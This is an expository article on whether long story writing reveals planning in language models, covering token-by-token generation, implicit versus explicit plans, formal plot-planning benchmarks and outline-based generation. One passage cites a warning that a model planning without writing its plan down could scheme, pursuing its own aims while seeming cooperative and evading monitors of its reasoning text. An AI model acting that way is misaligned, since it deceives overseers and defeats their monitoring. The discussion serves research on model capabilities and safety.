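# Long-form story writing as a test of planning in language models

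## What a long story is supposed to show about planning

Researchers use long-form story writing, among other tasks, to judge how far language models plan ahead. A language model is a program that continues text, and today's chatbots are built on large ones. A chatbot asked for a ten-chapter mystery may produce one in which a detail from the second chapter identifies the murderer in the last. Readers may naturally infer that the model had chosen the murderer by the time it wrote the second chapter. If so, long stories make it easier to observe planning, which is otherwise hard to detect. But the model could also have written the ending by reusing an earlier detail and following patterns learned from other mysteries.

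### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the result. A story of 30,000 words takes roughly 40,000 of these rounds, and the ordinary procedure never changes a token already written.

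The probability that the model gives to a whole story is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that the chain rule of probability holds for any distribution over texts. Even the works of a novelist who plots everything in advance can be factored into next-word probabilities. So the fact that a model "only predicts the next word" doesn't settle whether it plans, because a good enough predictor of a planner's next word would have to reproduce the effects of the plan.

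Doubts about planning came from watching models fail. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a mostly admiring study of an early version of GPT-4 that nonetheless criticized the model for lacking planning when it generated text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes the same criticism. It says that models produce text one word at a time, that their training does not explicitly teach them to plan far ahead, and that they cannot change a word once they have produced it. It illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. The prompt asks for the price of the pen first and the reasoning afterwards. The correct answer is 25 cents, but a model that opens with "50 cents" has to continue from a text that already contains the mistake.

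A story whose ending depends on its beginning seems to pose the same problem as a question that must be answered before it is worked out, but over many pages. The model has to write the opening chapter before it has worked out the events that the chapter must set up.

Some critics, including Yann LeCun, argue that errors must accumulate as a text gets longer. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that if each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or more than 86 per cent. This argument is weaker for stories, because the calculation assumes a single correct text and a story has many acceptable continuations. An unexpected token that would be an error in arithmetic may simply introduce a new character in a story.

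Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that next-token training may not teach a model to plan a story. During training, the model sees the true text up to each point and learns to predict the next token from it. In their example, Alex and Bob are fighting an Evil King. Bob turns on Alex, loses, and explains as he dies that he was a double agent who had orders to attack and failed on purpose. He then tells Alex the secret that defeats the king. A writer has to decide that Bob is a double agent before writing the betrayal. But a model given both the betrayal and the confession can predict the resolution by simple deduction. It learns that easy step first, which leaves little training signal to teach it that the betrayal was there to set up the confession. They guess that the resulting model would insert arbitrary twists and improvise around them.

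Bachmann and Nagarajan tested planning with a puzzle rather than stories, which they say would be hard to test. The puzzle was a graph with a central hub and several arms. The model received a shuffled list of the connections and the name of the node at the end of one arm, and had to write out the route from the hub. Only the first step is difficult, because after it each node has one way onward. Models up to the size of GPT-2 Large, trained on as many as 200,000 examples, chose the right arm about as often as blind guessing would. Even small models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle when they learned the route in reverse, starting from the goal. The experiment therefore shows a failure in small models on a puzzle designed to expose it. This is very different from a large model writing a novel, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they had not shown the failure in very large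 models or in everyday text.

Models have also changed a great deal since. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a "time horizon" for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which the system should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so language models can now see some long projects through. But these are mostly software tasks, and the systems that do them write notes, run their code, read the error messages and go back to fix things. We therefore can't tell much from a 27-hour horizon about how much of the planning happened inside the model and how much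 in what it wrote down.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* is one rough attempt to measure what a model can do without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 31 sets of short-answer problems and estimated a horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour. That range depends on ten imaginary sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, which the analysis oddly added because the model did so well on the existing problems. It scored the model at zero on all ten. Without them, the best fit is 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit, and a commenter objected that the model might well solve half of any real problems in the 2-to-4-hour range. An hour is still a small fraction of 27 hours, though the two figures come from different tasks and none of the tasks was a story.

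### Planning, explicit and implicit

From here on, "planning" means representing a later goal and choosing earlier steps because they lead to it. The reason for the choice is the hardest part to establish, since the steps in a story can lead to its ending even if the model didn't choose them for that reason.

An explicit plan is one the model writes out, as an outline or in its reasoning text, before or during the story. An implicit plan exists only in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token (some papers call this latent planning). In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) split planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word or event, which then helps bring about that word or event. In backward planning, the model uses the representation to shape the text in between so that it sets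 up the later word or event.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both forward and backward planning. In their smallest example, a model receives the words "Someone who handles financial records is" and continues with "an accountant". To get "an" right, the model has to represent "accountant" one word early. They found such a representation in the larger models, and suppressing it made "an" less likely. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and that representation may cause "Austin" to appear later, but "is" would have come next whatever the capital was. This is forward planning without backward planning, so it does not count under their definition.

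Hanna and Ameisen argue that being able to predict a model's upcoming text from its activations doesn't show that the model is planning. Several earlier studies had trained a small classifier to make such predictions and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could predict its output many steps ahead, but nobody would say that the model was planning.

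Planning distance is how far the planned word or event lies ahead of the current word. For "an accountant", the distance is one or two words. In the rhyming couplets that researchers have used to look for plans inside models, it is about a line. If a story's chapters run to 3,000 words, something planned in chapter 1 for chapter 10 is about 27,000 words away. Success at one distance is poor evidence of success at another. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model prepared internally varied with the task. For strings that follow a simple formal grammar, the preparation mainly concerned the next few tokens, while for route-finding puzzles it included a good deal of information about later tokens.

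If a model writes no reasoning text, any plan it carries across a 27,000-word story must be computed from the text so far, including the prompt. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) state this formally in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*: the output at position $i$ depends only on the model's fixed weights and the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_i$. The model keeps its earlier activations and can use them at later positions, so a plan formed at the end of chapter 1 could still affect chapter 10. But those activations are also computed from the text, so the model can't store a murderer's name that the text and weights don't already determine.

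If a plain language model writes the first chapter of a story, its internal state at the end of the chapter is the same as if a person had typed in that chapter after the same prompt. Any implicit plan the model has after writing chapter 1 is therefore one it would also form by reading it.

Activations can also carry information about later text even if the model did not prepare for it. Wu and colleagues contrast two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that is useless there but useful later. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what it needs for the current token, and this also helps later. To test these explanations, they trained models with the learning signal from later tokens to earlier positions cut off, so that no position could learn to prepare for a later one. On an artificial arithmetic task that rewards preparation, these models did little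 better than one that always answers zero. On ordinary language, models of GPT-2's size lost very little performance, which favours breadcrumbs, although pre-caching mattered more in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs, because in Google's Gemma 2 the features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting later tokens.

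In a story, breadcrumbs might look like this. While describing a tense household with a weapon in it, the model represents something like "danger" because the next sentence needs it. The same representation makes a shooting in chapter 10 easier to predict. A classifier would pick it up, and no plan need exist. (Breadcrumbs do not rule planning out either. The "accountant" representation is useful for the very next token, and it is still a plan.)

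A reasoning model avoids some of these limits because it can refer back to its reasoning as it writes the story. It can write "the daughter shoots the lodger in chapter 10" before starting chapter 1, and that sentence stays in its context throughout. The chapters still may not follow the outline, and a reader who sees only the finished story cannot tell whether the model wrote one.

The interpretability researchers who look for implicit plans do so partly for AI safety. One common safety measure is to monitor what a model writes while it works, including its reasoning text. Hanna and Ameisen warn that if a model can plan without writing the plan down, it could scheme, meaning pursue its own aims while appearing to cooperate, without alerting the monitor. Maar and colleagues say, more mildly, that understanding how models plan can inform decisions about AI safety and control. Story writing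 is a harmless way to study the same ability, provided that stories do reveal it.

### From a coherent story to a plan

Using a long story as a test of planning means inferring from the story's coherence that the model planned it. A coherent story here is one that has no contradictions and whose events follow from one another and add up to a whole.

A coherent story is stronger evidence of planning if models that don't plan rarely write one. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model plans, and that a planning model would write a coherent story nine times in ten. If a model that did not plan would do so one time in ten, a coherent story should raise the judge's estimate to 90 per cent. If it would do so eight times in ten, the estimate should rise only to 53 per cent. In 2023 it was reasonable to think the first case was closer to the truth.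 Whether it still is depends on how well the four main rival explanations account for coherent stories.

Suppose that in chapter 1 of a ten-chapter story, a ferryman's widow shows her new lodger around the house, where her husband's desk holds a revolver. In chapter 4, her daughter learns where the desk key hangs. In chapter 10, the daughter shoots the lodger.

If the model planned the shooting, it already had some representation of it, in an outline or in its activations, when it wrote about the desk, and that representation led it to put the revolver in the drawer and the key in chapter 4. Removing that representation should make the shooting less likely and also change the preparations. For example, the desk might hold only letters, and chapter 4 might be about something else.

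Now suppose the model was improvising with a good memory. It described the desk because the lodger was being shown the house, and it put a revolver inside because a dead ferryman might leave one there. It had not planned a shooting. It wrote each later chapter only to fit the earlier text, so the revolver stayed where it was and the key stayed on its hook. When the daughter was cornered in the study in chapter 10, the revolver was already in a drawer a few steps away. A model that can take in the whole story at once, as current ones can at this length, might write all ten chapters this way without a contradiction. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) compares the same two explanations on the much smaller scale of a rhyming line, and found no sign in four small open models that the rhyme was planned at the start of the line.

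The revolver may also have gone off because guns in stories usually do. Chekhov's advice that a gun displayed early in a play must be fired before the end is among the best-known rules of storytelling, and many thrillers follow it. A model trained on them may have learned the pattern, so that a shot becomes more likely with each chapter even if the model has no plan for this widow and this lodger. The distinction between this and planning is not sharp. If the model already represented the coming shot in chapter 1, and that representation shaped chapter 4, then it did plan, even if the plan came only from the genre. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models frequently leave such guns unfired, even when they have the necessary context. A fired gun is therefore somewhat better evidence of planning than it would be if every model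 fired every gun, at least when nobody has picked the story from a batch of fifty.

A story may follow a plan that the model didn't make. The user's prompt might have said that the daughter kills the lodger with her father's revolver, or the plot might have come from other software. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (Wang and Kreminski, 2025) describes a family of programs that start from a desired final state of the story world and search for a sequence of characters' actions that reaches it. In one system, TattleTale, a program of this kind builds the plot and a language model follows it. The foresight in such stories belongs to the user or to the search program, whereas an outline that the model wrote for itself counts as its own explicit plan. The finished chapters look alike in both cases, so anyone judging such a story needs to see the full prompt, including any instructions that the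 product adds without showing the user.

A detail can also look planned by accident. Suppose chapter 1 says that one of the revolver's cartridges is green with age, only because the sampling routine happened to pick an unlikely word and the model built the sentence around it. In chapter 10 the daughter pulls the trigger, that cartridge fails, and the lodger has time for one sentence before the second shot. A reader would think the green cartridge was planned from the start, but the model gave it a purpose only in chapter 10. Memory alone would only have kept the cartridge green. This is close to what Bachmann and Nagarajan predicted, arbitrary events with improvisation on top, except that they expected the results to be contrived, and a model that writes better sentences might make them elegant.

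The ten chapters could be identical, word for word, under all five explanations. The explanations differ on what the model was doing while it wrote chapter 1, and on what would have happened under different conditions. More than one can also apply to the same story. A model might take the shooting from stock plots, improvise until chapter 6, and only then choose the lodger as the victim and begin to prepare for the shooting. It would then have planned four chapters ahead rather than nine.

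### How people write

Holding models to a standard of planning that novelists do not meet would be unfair. Linda Flower and John Hayes drew on recordings of people thinking aloud while they wrote. In *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), they argued that planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing can interrupt one another at any moment, rather than happening in separate stages of planning, drafting and correcting. In their account, writers set goals and subgoals, and sometimes replace a major goal because of what they have learned by writing.

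Some novelists work without an outline. Stephen King says in *On Writing* (2000) that he distrusts plotting, prefers to begin with a situation, and often does not know how a book will end. He recalls being stuck several hundred pages into *The Stand* until he thought of having a bomb go off among his characters, which gave him something to write toward. So a coherent novel is not evidence that its writer knew the ending from the start, and a writer without an outline may still plan. King's planning came late and covered part of the book. The same may be true of a model, which is a reason to ask when a plan appeared and how much of the story it covered before asking whether the model "plans".

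The comparison fails on revision. Wang and Kreminski describe authors as building up a mental model of the story world, imagining several possible plotlines, keeping the best and only then turning them into text, and they note that a language model would somehow have to do all this by predicting a sequence. People also rewrite. A novelist who discovers in chapter 10 that somebody needs a gun can go back and put one in chapter 1, and no reader will ever know. A plain model writing straight through cannot, which is much of why its stories seemed such a clean test: an early detail that pays off later must have been on the page before the payoff was. (Dickens, publishing in monthly parts, was in a similar position, with the early chapters already in his readers' hands.)

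Models that work as agents no longer have this limitation. An agent can keep its draft in a file and edit it, so it can write the shooting first and then go back to put the revolver in the desk. The finished story could look the same as one planned from the first line, and only the saved drafts would show the difference.

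## Choosing the task: open stories, fixed endings and formal plot problems

A researcher who cannot see a model's drafts can still choose what it writes, but the tasks that most resemble ordinary requests are harder to check. People do ask chatbots for things like a ten-chapter mystery, but no program can tell whether the result took planning. In a formal plot problem, the model must reach a given ending using only actions from a list. A program can check every step of the answer, but the answer is not a story people would read for pleasure.

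### Open prompts, continuations and fixed endings

An open prompt leaves almost everything to the model. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask for a novel about Jeff with a set number of chapters and a minimum length for each. Because the model chooses the ending, it can pick one that suits whatever it has already written, so a model that never planned ahead is at little disadvantage. A good story could therefore come from planning, good memory, a stock plot or luck. It does at least show that the model can arrive at its own ending, which the more controlled tasks don't let it do.

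In a continuation task, the researcher supplies the opening. Suppose the model receives the first four chapters about the ferryman's widow and her lodger, which introduce the revolver and the key. It didn't plant either of them, so their presence says nothing about its planning, and good memory is enough to make use of them later. The advantage is that every model starts from the same page. *I Can't Believe LLMs Still Can't Write Drama* (2026) used continuation to compare eight frontier models on drama scripts, with 8,824 evaluations in all. No model led on every quality. GPT-5.2 came first for narrative efficiency and fourth for emotional depth, for example. On two of the five qualities where human and model judges both gave scores, their agreement was not statistically significant, so a shared opening had not made the scripts easy to score. (ConStory-Bench, which a later section describes,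 mixes several kinds of writing task.)

Fixing the ending as well gives the model a goal. It might be given the lodger's arrival and the shooting and have to write the eight chapters in between. A model that only fits each passage to the previous one will usually fail to reach the ending. But it could still get there by improvising until chapter 8 and then using chapter 9 to bring everyone into the study, or by borrowing a stock plot in which a suspicious lodger is killed. The useful evidence of planning is how early the story begins to prepare for the ending. A later section describes a test of this, which pairs the same opening with two different endings and compares the early chapters.

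Published tests with text fixed on both sides have used much smaller gaps. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from short stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and had 20 open models fill the gaps. They stopped at three sentences because a larger gap might remove too much for the task to be well defined. A language model acting as judge gave the highest score, 4.02 out of 5, to a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 3.71 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Telling models to reason step by step raised scores by 0.6 per cent. The task seems mostly to test whether a sentence fits its neighbours, since model size and reasoning would probably have helped more if it required much planning. The judge may also have affected the ranking, because the Llama model did better than the small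 Gemma on automatic measures of similarity to the missing text.

### Lists of things that must appear

Another way to make a story checkable is to list what it must contain. In *PlotMachines*, Rashkin, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) gave models an unordered list of phrases that all had to appear in the story. They contrast this with a writing prompt, which is more abstract and often only a starting point. Because the list is unordered, the model has to work out where each phrase belongs. For example, they point out that the protagonist's death usually suits the end better than the beginning.

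That ordering may take planning, but the automatic scores don't measure it. *Fast-Slow-Thinking* (2025) used 200 problems, each asking for a story that contains 20 to 30 given words. One score is the share of stories that include every word, and the other is the average percentage of words missing. A model could earn full marks on both by working the next unused word into each sentence, without planning the story. Human readers still had to judge whether the plot developed.

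He and colleagues make the list stricter by tying items to specific sections. A designated section must contain a certain keyword, begin with a certain letter or follow a certain theme. This is a good test of whether a model can follow an instruction far into a text, but the model can obey the instruction for section 80 when it gets there, without having prepared anything in section 10. The same is true of most requirements that a program can check by searching for a word.

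### Why a longer story is not always a harder one

Any of these tasks can be made longer, but a longer story doesn't always require more planning. A writer can plan a hundred-chapter adventure one chapter at a time if the hero leaves town at the end of each, but may need to plan all of a three-page story whose last line changes the meaning of its first. The distance between setups and payoffs and the number of things that must be in place before the ending can happen are better guides to difficulty than length.

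Models also miss requested lengths, sometimes by a wide margin. VOLTBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, asks for between 5 and 500 sections and runs each request five times. On a 100-section task with a target of about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words in seven sections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176 words in two sections, yet the model judge gave it a quality score of 88.7 per cent, the second highest among the models. LongWriter-8B, a model trained specially for long texts, averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of 2,866 between runs.

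Above 50 sections, no model completed the task as instructed. Some stopped early with remarks like "I hope these sections are helpful," and others wrote the first few sections and jumped to the last. Models also missed keywords and other local requirements. When the request covered 500 sections and placed requirements on 100 of them, no model got more than 40 right. A story that jumps from chapter 6 to chapter 100 will have a poor ending, but the cause may be a failure to keep writing rather than poor planning.

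He and colleagues fixed much of this with GLoBo, a method that changes the probabilities from which the sampling routine picks each token. It blocks the token that ends the text until the last section, and makes the next heading much more likely once a section has reached its target length. GLoBo raised Qwen2.5-7B's average length from 445 words to 15,651, and the judge scored its stories at 86.7 per cent both with and without the method. The 35-fold increase in length came from a rule about when to stop, since GLoBo gives the model no information about later events in the story.

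Most of the models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures don't show what current models can write. The confusion between length and planning remains, though. A fair comparison needs stories of similar actual length and should count unfinished stories separately from badly planned ones.

### Plots as planning problems

Programs were making up stories long before language models. In the 1970s, James Meehan wrote TALE-SPIN, which produced fables about woodland animals by simulating their world and recounting what happened. If Joe Bear was hungry, he tried to get something to eat. If he wanted help from Irving Bird and the two weren't close friends, he might have to offer a worm in return.

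Natalie Dehn objected in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (1981) that this simulates the world and leaves out the author. Her example is the visit to Lando in *The Empire Strikes Back*. A viewer would say that Princess Leia and Han Solo go there because they need a place to hide. A simulator would need Lando to be in its world from the start, before their ship breaks down. An author can invent him on the spot to take Solo out of the action for a while, so that Luke Skywalker can be the hero.

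Planning programs like the one behind TattleTale restore some of the author's foresight, because they search for actions that lead to a chosen ending. However, they accept any sequence of actions that reaches it. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) gives the example of a king, a knight and a princess, and an ending in which the king is dead and the princess is locked in a tower. A planner may well produce a story in which the princess kills the king and then locks herself in, which is a correct solution but baffling as a story.

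Riedl and Young's own planner, IPOCL, separates the author's goals from the characters'. For example, the author may want the story to end with the king dead, which the king presumably doesn't want. Every deliberate action must serve some goal of the character who performs it, and something in the story must have given the character that goal. IPOCL works backwards, picking a condition that nothing yet satisfies and adding an action to bring it about. This is planning in the full sense, because each step is included to make something later in the story possible.

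To see whether motives helped readers, Riedl and Young had 32 students read one of two versions of a plot about Aladdin and rate possible answers to questions about why characters acted as they did. Aladdin kills the genie for no stated reason in the version from an ordinary planner, while in IPOCL's version the genie frightens him first. Answers expected to rate well averaged 3.20 on a four-point scale for IPOCL's story and 2.99 for the other, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

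### What makes a formal plot valid

In June 2025, Wang and Kreminski used this tradition to test language models. Their problems consist of characters, facts about the world that can change, and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. In the ferryman's house, "the daughter unlocks the desk" might require her to be in the study and have the key, and the effect would be an open desk.

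A plot is a list of actions $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_n$. Let $s_0$ be the initial situation and $s_{i+1}$ the situation after action $a_i$. The plot is causally sound if each action $a_i$ has its preconditions met in $s_i$ and the last situation, $s_{n+1}$, counts as the required ending. An action $a_i$ has a causal link to a later action $a_j$, written $a_i \xrightarrow{p} a_j$, when it makes true a fact $p$ that $a_j$ needs. Such links formalize setup and payoff, as when taking the key from its hook lets a character unlock the desk.

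To count as intentional, a plot must also place every deliberate action in a commitment frame, a series of actions that one character performs in pursuit of one goal. An earlier event must give the character the goal, the final action must achieve it, and causal links must connect each of the other actions to that final one. If the daughter sees the lodger threaten her mother, then takes the key, unlocks the desk, picks up the revolver and shoots him, the frame is complete. If no event gives her a reason to want him dead, the plot is invalid, even if a reader could easily guess one.

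In IPOCL, every character's intention had to succeed, so a hero could not defeat a villain. Riedl and Young acknowledged this serious limitation. Later work by Stephen Ware and others allowed characters to intend actions that they never carry out. A conflict arises when an action in one character's frame would undo a fact that an action in another character's frame depends on, and at least one of the two actions does not happen. For example, the lodger throws the key into the river, so the daughter never unlocks the desk.

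Wang and Kreminski used Clingo, a logic solver, to check the plots. They translated the rules of the story world, the initial situation, the required ending and the model's proposed actions into logical statements, and the solver tests whether all of them can be true together. If the daughter fires at step 5 without having picked up the revolver, the statements contradict each other and the plot fails. To handle motives, they adapted a method from *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning*, by Patrik Haslum, which turns intentions into ordinary facts. "The daughter intends the lodger's death" becomes a precondition that some earlier event must make true. Other rules detect when one character's action undoes something another character's action needs. Unlike a human or model judge, the solver gives the same plot the same verdict every time.

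### Secret Agent, Aladdin and Western

In Secret Agent, a spy has to collect the items that will get him past the guards and kill a mastermind. The shortest solution has seven steps. Only the spy makes plans, and his goal is also the goal of the story, so the problem tests only causal soundness.

Solving the Aladdin problem takes at least twelve steps. A dragon has the magic lamp, only Aladdin can slay the dragon, and King Jafar can give Aladdin orders. The story must end with Jafar married to Jasmine and the genie dead. Knowing the familiar tale helps little, because in it Aladdin marries Jasmine. The model has to make Jafar, who wants the lamp, order Aladdin to get it, and then give some character a reason to kill the genie.

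In Western, a parent tries to steal medicine for a child with a snakebite, the shop owner tries to get it back, and the sheriff wants to kill the parent for stealing. The model must produce a conflict, and the shortest plot that does so has six steps.

The prompts explained the world, the actions and the definitions in plain English. Each model made 30 attempts at each problem:

| Problem | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
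|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Agent | 13/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Secret Agent, with feedback after each action | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Aladdin | 0/30 | 14/30 | 15/30 |
| Western | 3/30 | 20/30 | 6/30 |

The two reasoning models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did far better than GPT-4o on Aladdin. With 30 attempts, the difference between 14 and 15 is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between o1 and Claude on Western is large. Wang and Kreminski attribute this gap to Claude's trouble with the definition of an action that a character intends but doesn't carry out.

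The feedback row is ambiguous evidence about planning. The model proposed one action at a time, and the solver reported either the new situation or the reason the action was impossible. GPT-4o's jump from 13 to 29 suggests that, without feedback, it often headed in roughly the right direction but failed to keep track of the current situation. But feedback also lets a model reach the ending by trial and error, with less need to look ahead.

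Riedl and Young had published a full solution to Aladdin years earlier, and it could have been in the models' training data. Larger, randomly generated versions of the problems guard against this. For Secret Agent, Wang and Kreminski scattered the gun, the key and obstacles over grids of up to 16 by 16 squares, and success fell as the grids grew. For Aladdin, they inserted courtiers between the king and Aladdin, so that orders had to pass down a chain of loyalty. Adding one courtier significantly reduced o1's success rate. The size of the search doesn't explain this, because by their formulas Aladdin with one courtier has 666 possible actions and Secret Agent on a 10-by-10 grid has 608, yet o1 did much better on Secret Agent. For Western, they increased the number of snakebitten adventurers and always stocked the shop with one medicine too few. The success rate dropped sharply between two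 and three adventurers, and again between ten and twelve.

### How the plots failed

On large grids, models tended to skip steps. The spy would correctly collect the gun and the key before facing the guard, but turn up in places he had no way to reach. That looks like a correct outline with faulty details. GPT-4o sometimes did the opposite, even with feedback. The spy set off for the gun, changed course for the key, then turned back for the gun, and got neither. Each move was legal, but the goal changed every few steps, so it had little influence on which moves the model chose.

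Most of o1's failed Aladdin plots were causally sound but contained actions without a valid motive. Aladdin might have a valid motive for killing the dragon, because it threatened him, but then take the lamp for no reason in the plot. The model often supplied a motive from outside the plot, although the prompt told it not to. Wang and Kreminski suspect that the model learned this habit from ordinary stories, which describe what characters do but seldom explain why.

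In the Western stories, Wang and Kreminski had not required intended but unperformed actions to be possible, so an adventurer could "intend" to take the medicine from the other side of the map. Two such intentions could count as a conflict even if nobody had gone to the shop. In other plots, one adventurer was bitten repeatedly until the medicine ran short. These are terrible stories, but they are still decent evidence that the model represented the goal and chose steps that led to it, since nothing in ordinary fiction would suggest those steps.

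Most of the planning in these experiments was probably explicit. The o1 model used about 10,000 tokens for a solution to Aladdin, whose shortest plot has twelve steps. Glaive, a conventional story planner, solves it in 0.06 seconds. The o1 result shows that the model could work toward a given ending by reasoning in text, but not whether it would represent an ending in its activations while writing a story straight through.

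### What newer models can do

These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Planning has since improved so much that a seven-step spy story is no longer a serious test. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) tested newer models on 360 new planning problems, involving tasks such as stacking blocks and moving cargo. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one of them with a valid plan of 1,729 steps. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so familiar words can't account for much of its success.

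Today's models would probably have little trouble with the twelve-step Aladdin problem either, but that guess is based on block stacking, which involves no motives. The evidence from stories is less favorable. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories, a task between free prose and formal plots. Each story had a record of established facts and a list of commitments, such as an event that must come before another or a goal that the player must reach. One model narrated while another played a troublesome character who tried to skip ahead or make accusations without evidence. After each turn, model judges checked the new passage against the record, and any confirmed conflict ended the story.

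GPT-5.2, the best narrator, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42 per cent of stories. Only a few runs reached all the required goals. The most common failure was contradicting an established fact, such as having a character walk through a locked door. A narrator could make this consistency error while still steering well toward the ending. Because one contradiction stopped the story, the small number of completed plots is weak evidence of how the narrators would have handled the rest.

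### Does a valid plot make a good story?

Wang and Kreminski had a reasonable case for using formal problems, because even experts with detailed criteria disagree widely about the same stories, whereas a solver can determine whether a plot is sound. They anticipated the objection that ideas like believability are fuzzy and belong to statistics rather than logic. They answered that the formal concepts would stay useful for understanding and guiding stories even if language models replaced the old planners. Some system builders agree. In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026), language models propose events, but every change to the story still passes through explicit preconditions and effects.

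However, validity is a low bar. In *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026), a symbolic planner given the Aladdin problem produced a plot in which the dragon hands over the lamp because it has fallen in love with Aladdin. The dragon has a motive, but readers might not accept it.

Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier (2026) put that question to readers in *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability*. They compared Sabre, a planner that justifies each action by the character's goals and beliefs, with Halberd, which uses a language model to judge which actions make sense. Readers marked 32 per cent of Halberd's actions as not making sense, compared with 21 per cent of Sabre's, even though all of Sabre's had a formal justification. These figures are shaky because the readers agreed with one another little more than chance would produce. When other readers chose between pairs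 of stories, they picked Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times, so stricter logic may have removed some odd moments without making people like the stories better.

Dehn's criticism of TALE-SPIN also applies to formal problems. She argued that an author looks for steps toward a goal but also, more importantly, for better goals. In her example, a shy man takes a job as a door-to-door salesman, can't bring himself to knock on doors, and succeeds by sending letters. The author then notices that a shy man would never take such a job, and adds a mother with an expensive illness to explain why he did. Wang and Kreminski's rules wouldn't let the author add the mother, because they fix the cast and the actions in advance.

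A model could therefore master formal plots and still write dull fiction, or fail at them and write well. But the author wanted the man on those doorsteps and went back to add the mother as a reason for him to be there, which is planning. A formal problem can test that kind of planning, but not the ability to decide which scenes are worth planning for.

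## Comparing stories written with and without an outline

An outline is a plan that anyone can read and a researcher can easily remove. Researchers have compared stories written with and without outlines since at least 2018, and readers have often preferred the ones with outlines. This doesn't necessarily show that models can't plan a story unaided, because the stories usually differed in other ways too, such as their length, the amount of computation used to write them, and what the model could look up while writing.

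### How plan-then-write works

A plan-then-write system usually begins with a premise of a sentence or two, such as "A ferryman's widow takes in a lodger, and her daughter ends up shooting him." The model expands this into an outline with an entry for each chapter. It may then expand the entries into scenes, so that "the daughter learns where the key is" becomes a scene in which she goes looking for candles and sees her mother hang up the key. The model drafts the story one scene or chapter at a time. Each prompt contains the relevant part of the outline and context from the story so far, such as the previous page, a summary or a list of facts. In some systems, the model then checks the draft against the outline and the earlier chapters in a separate call, and revises whatever failed the check in another.

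An outline reduces how far ahead a model has to plan. The revolver and the shooting are about 27,000 words apart in the story but only about 450 words apart in an outline with 50 words per chapter. A model that can only plan a few hundred words ahead might therefore still manage a whole novel by outlining it first. The model writes the outline one token at a time and can improvise it, just as it can improvise a story. But once the outline exists, the shooting is in the prompt when the model drafts chapter 1, so the model can choose details that lead to it.

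### From one-line premises to detailed outlines

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, tested about the smallest possible plan, a premise. They collected 303,358 stories from a Reddit forum where people post premises for others to write about, and trained one network to write premises and another to turn a premise into a story. Judges compared 400 of these stories with 400 from a network that wrote without a premise, and preferred the stories with a premise 67 per cent of the time. However, the stories were only 150 words long, and the premise may explain only part of the preference, because the network without one had a different design and was about half the size.

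Fan and colleagues also found that their ordinary networks made little use of the premise, because predicting a word from nearby words is easier than working out how it relates to the premise. They had to train a second network on top of the first to learn what the first had missed.

*Plan-And-Write* (Yao et al., 2018) generated five-sentence stories from a plan with one keyword per sentence. In the static version, the model chose all five keywords before writing, which fixed the ending in advance. In the dynamic version, it chose each keyword after writing the previous sentence, which is closer to improvisation. Planned stories scored higher for coherence and relevance to the topic than stories written without a full plan, in both human and automatic evaluations.

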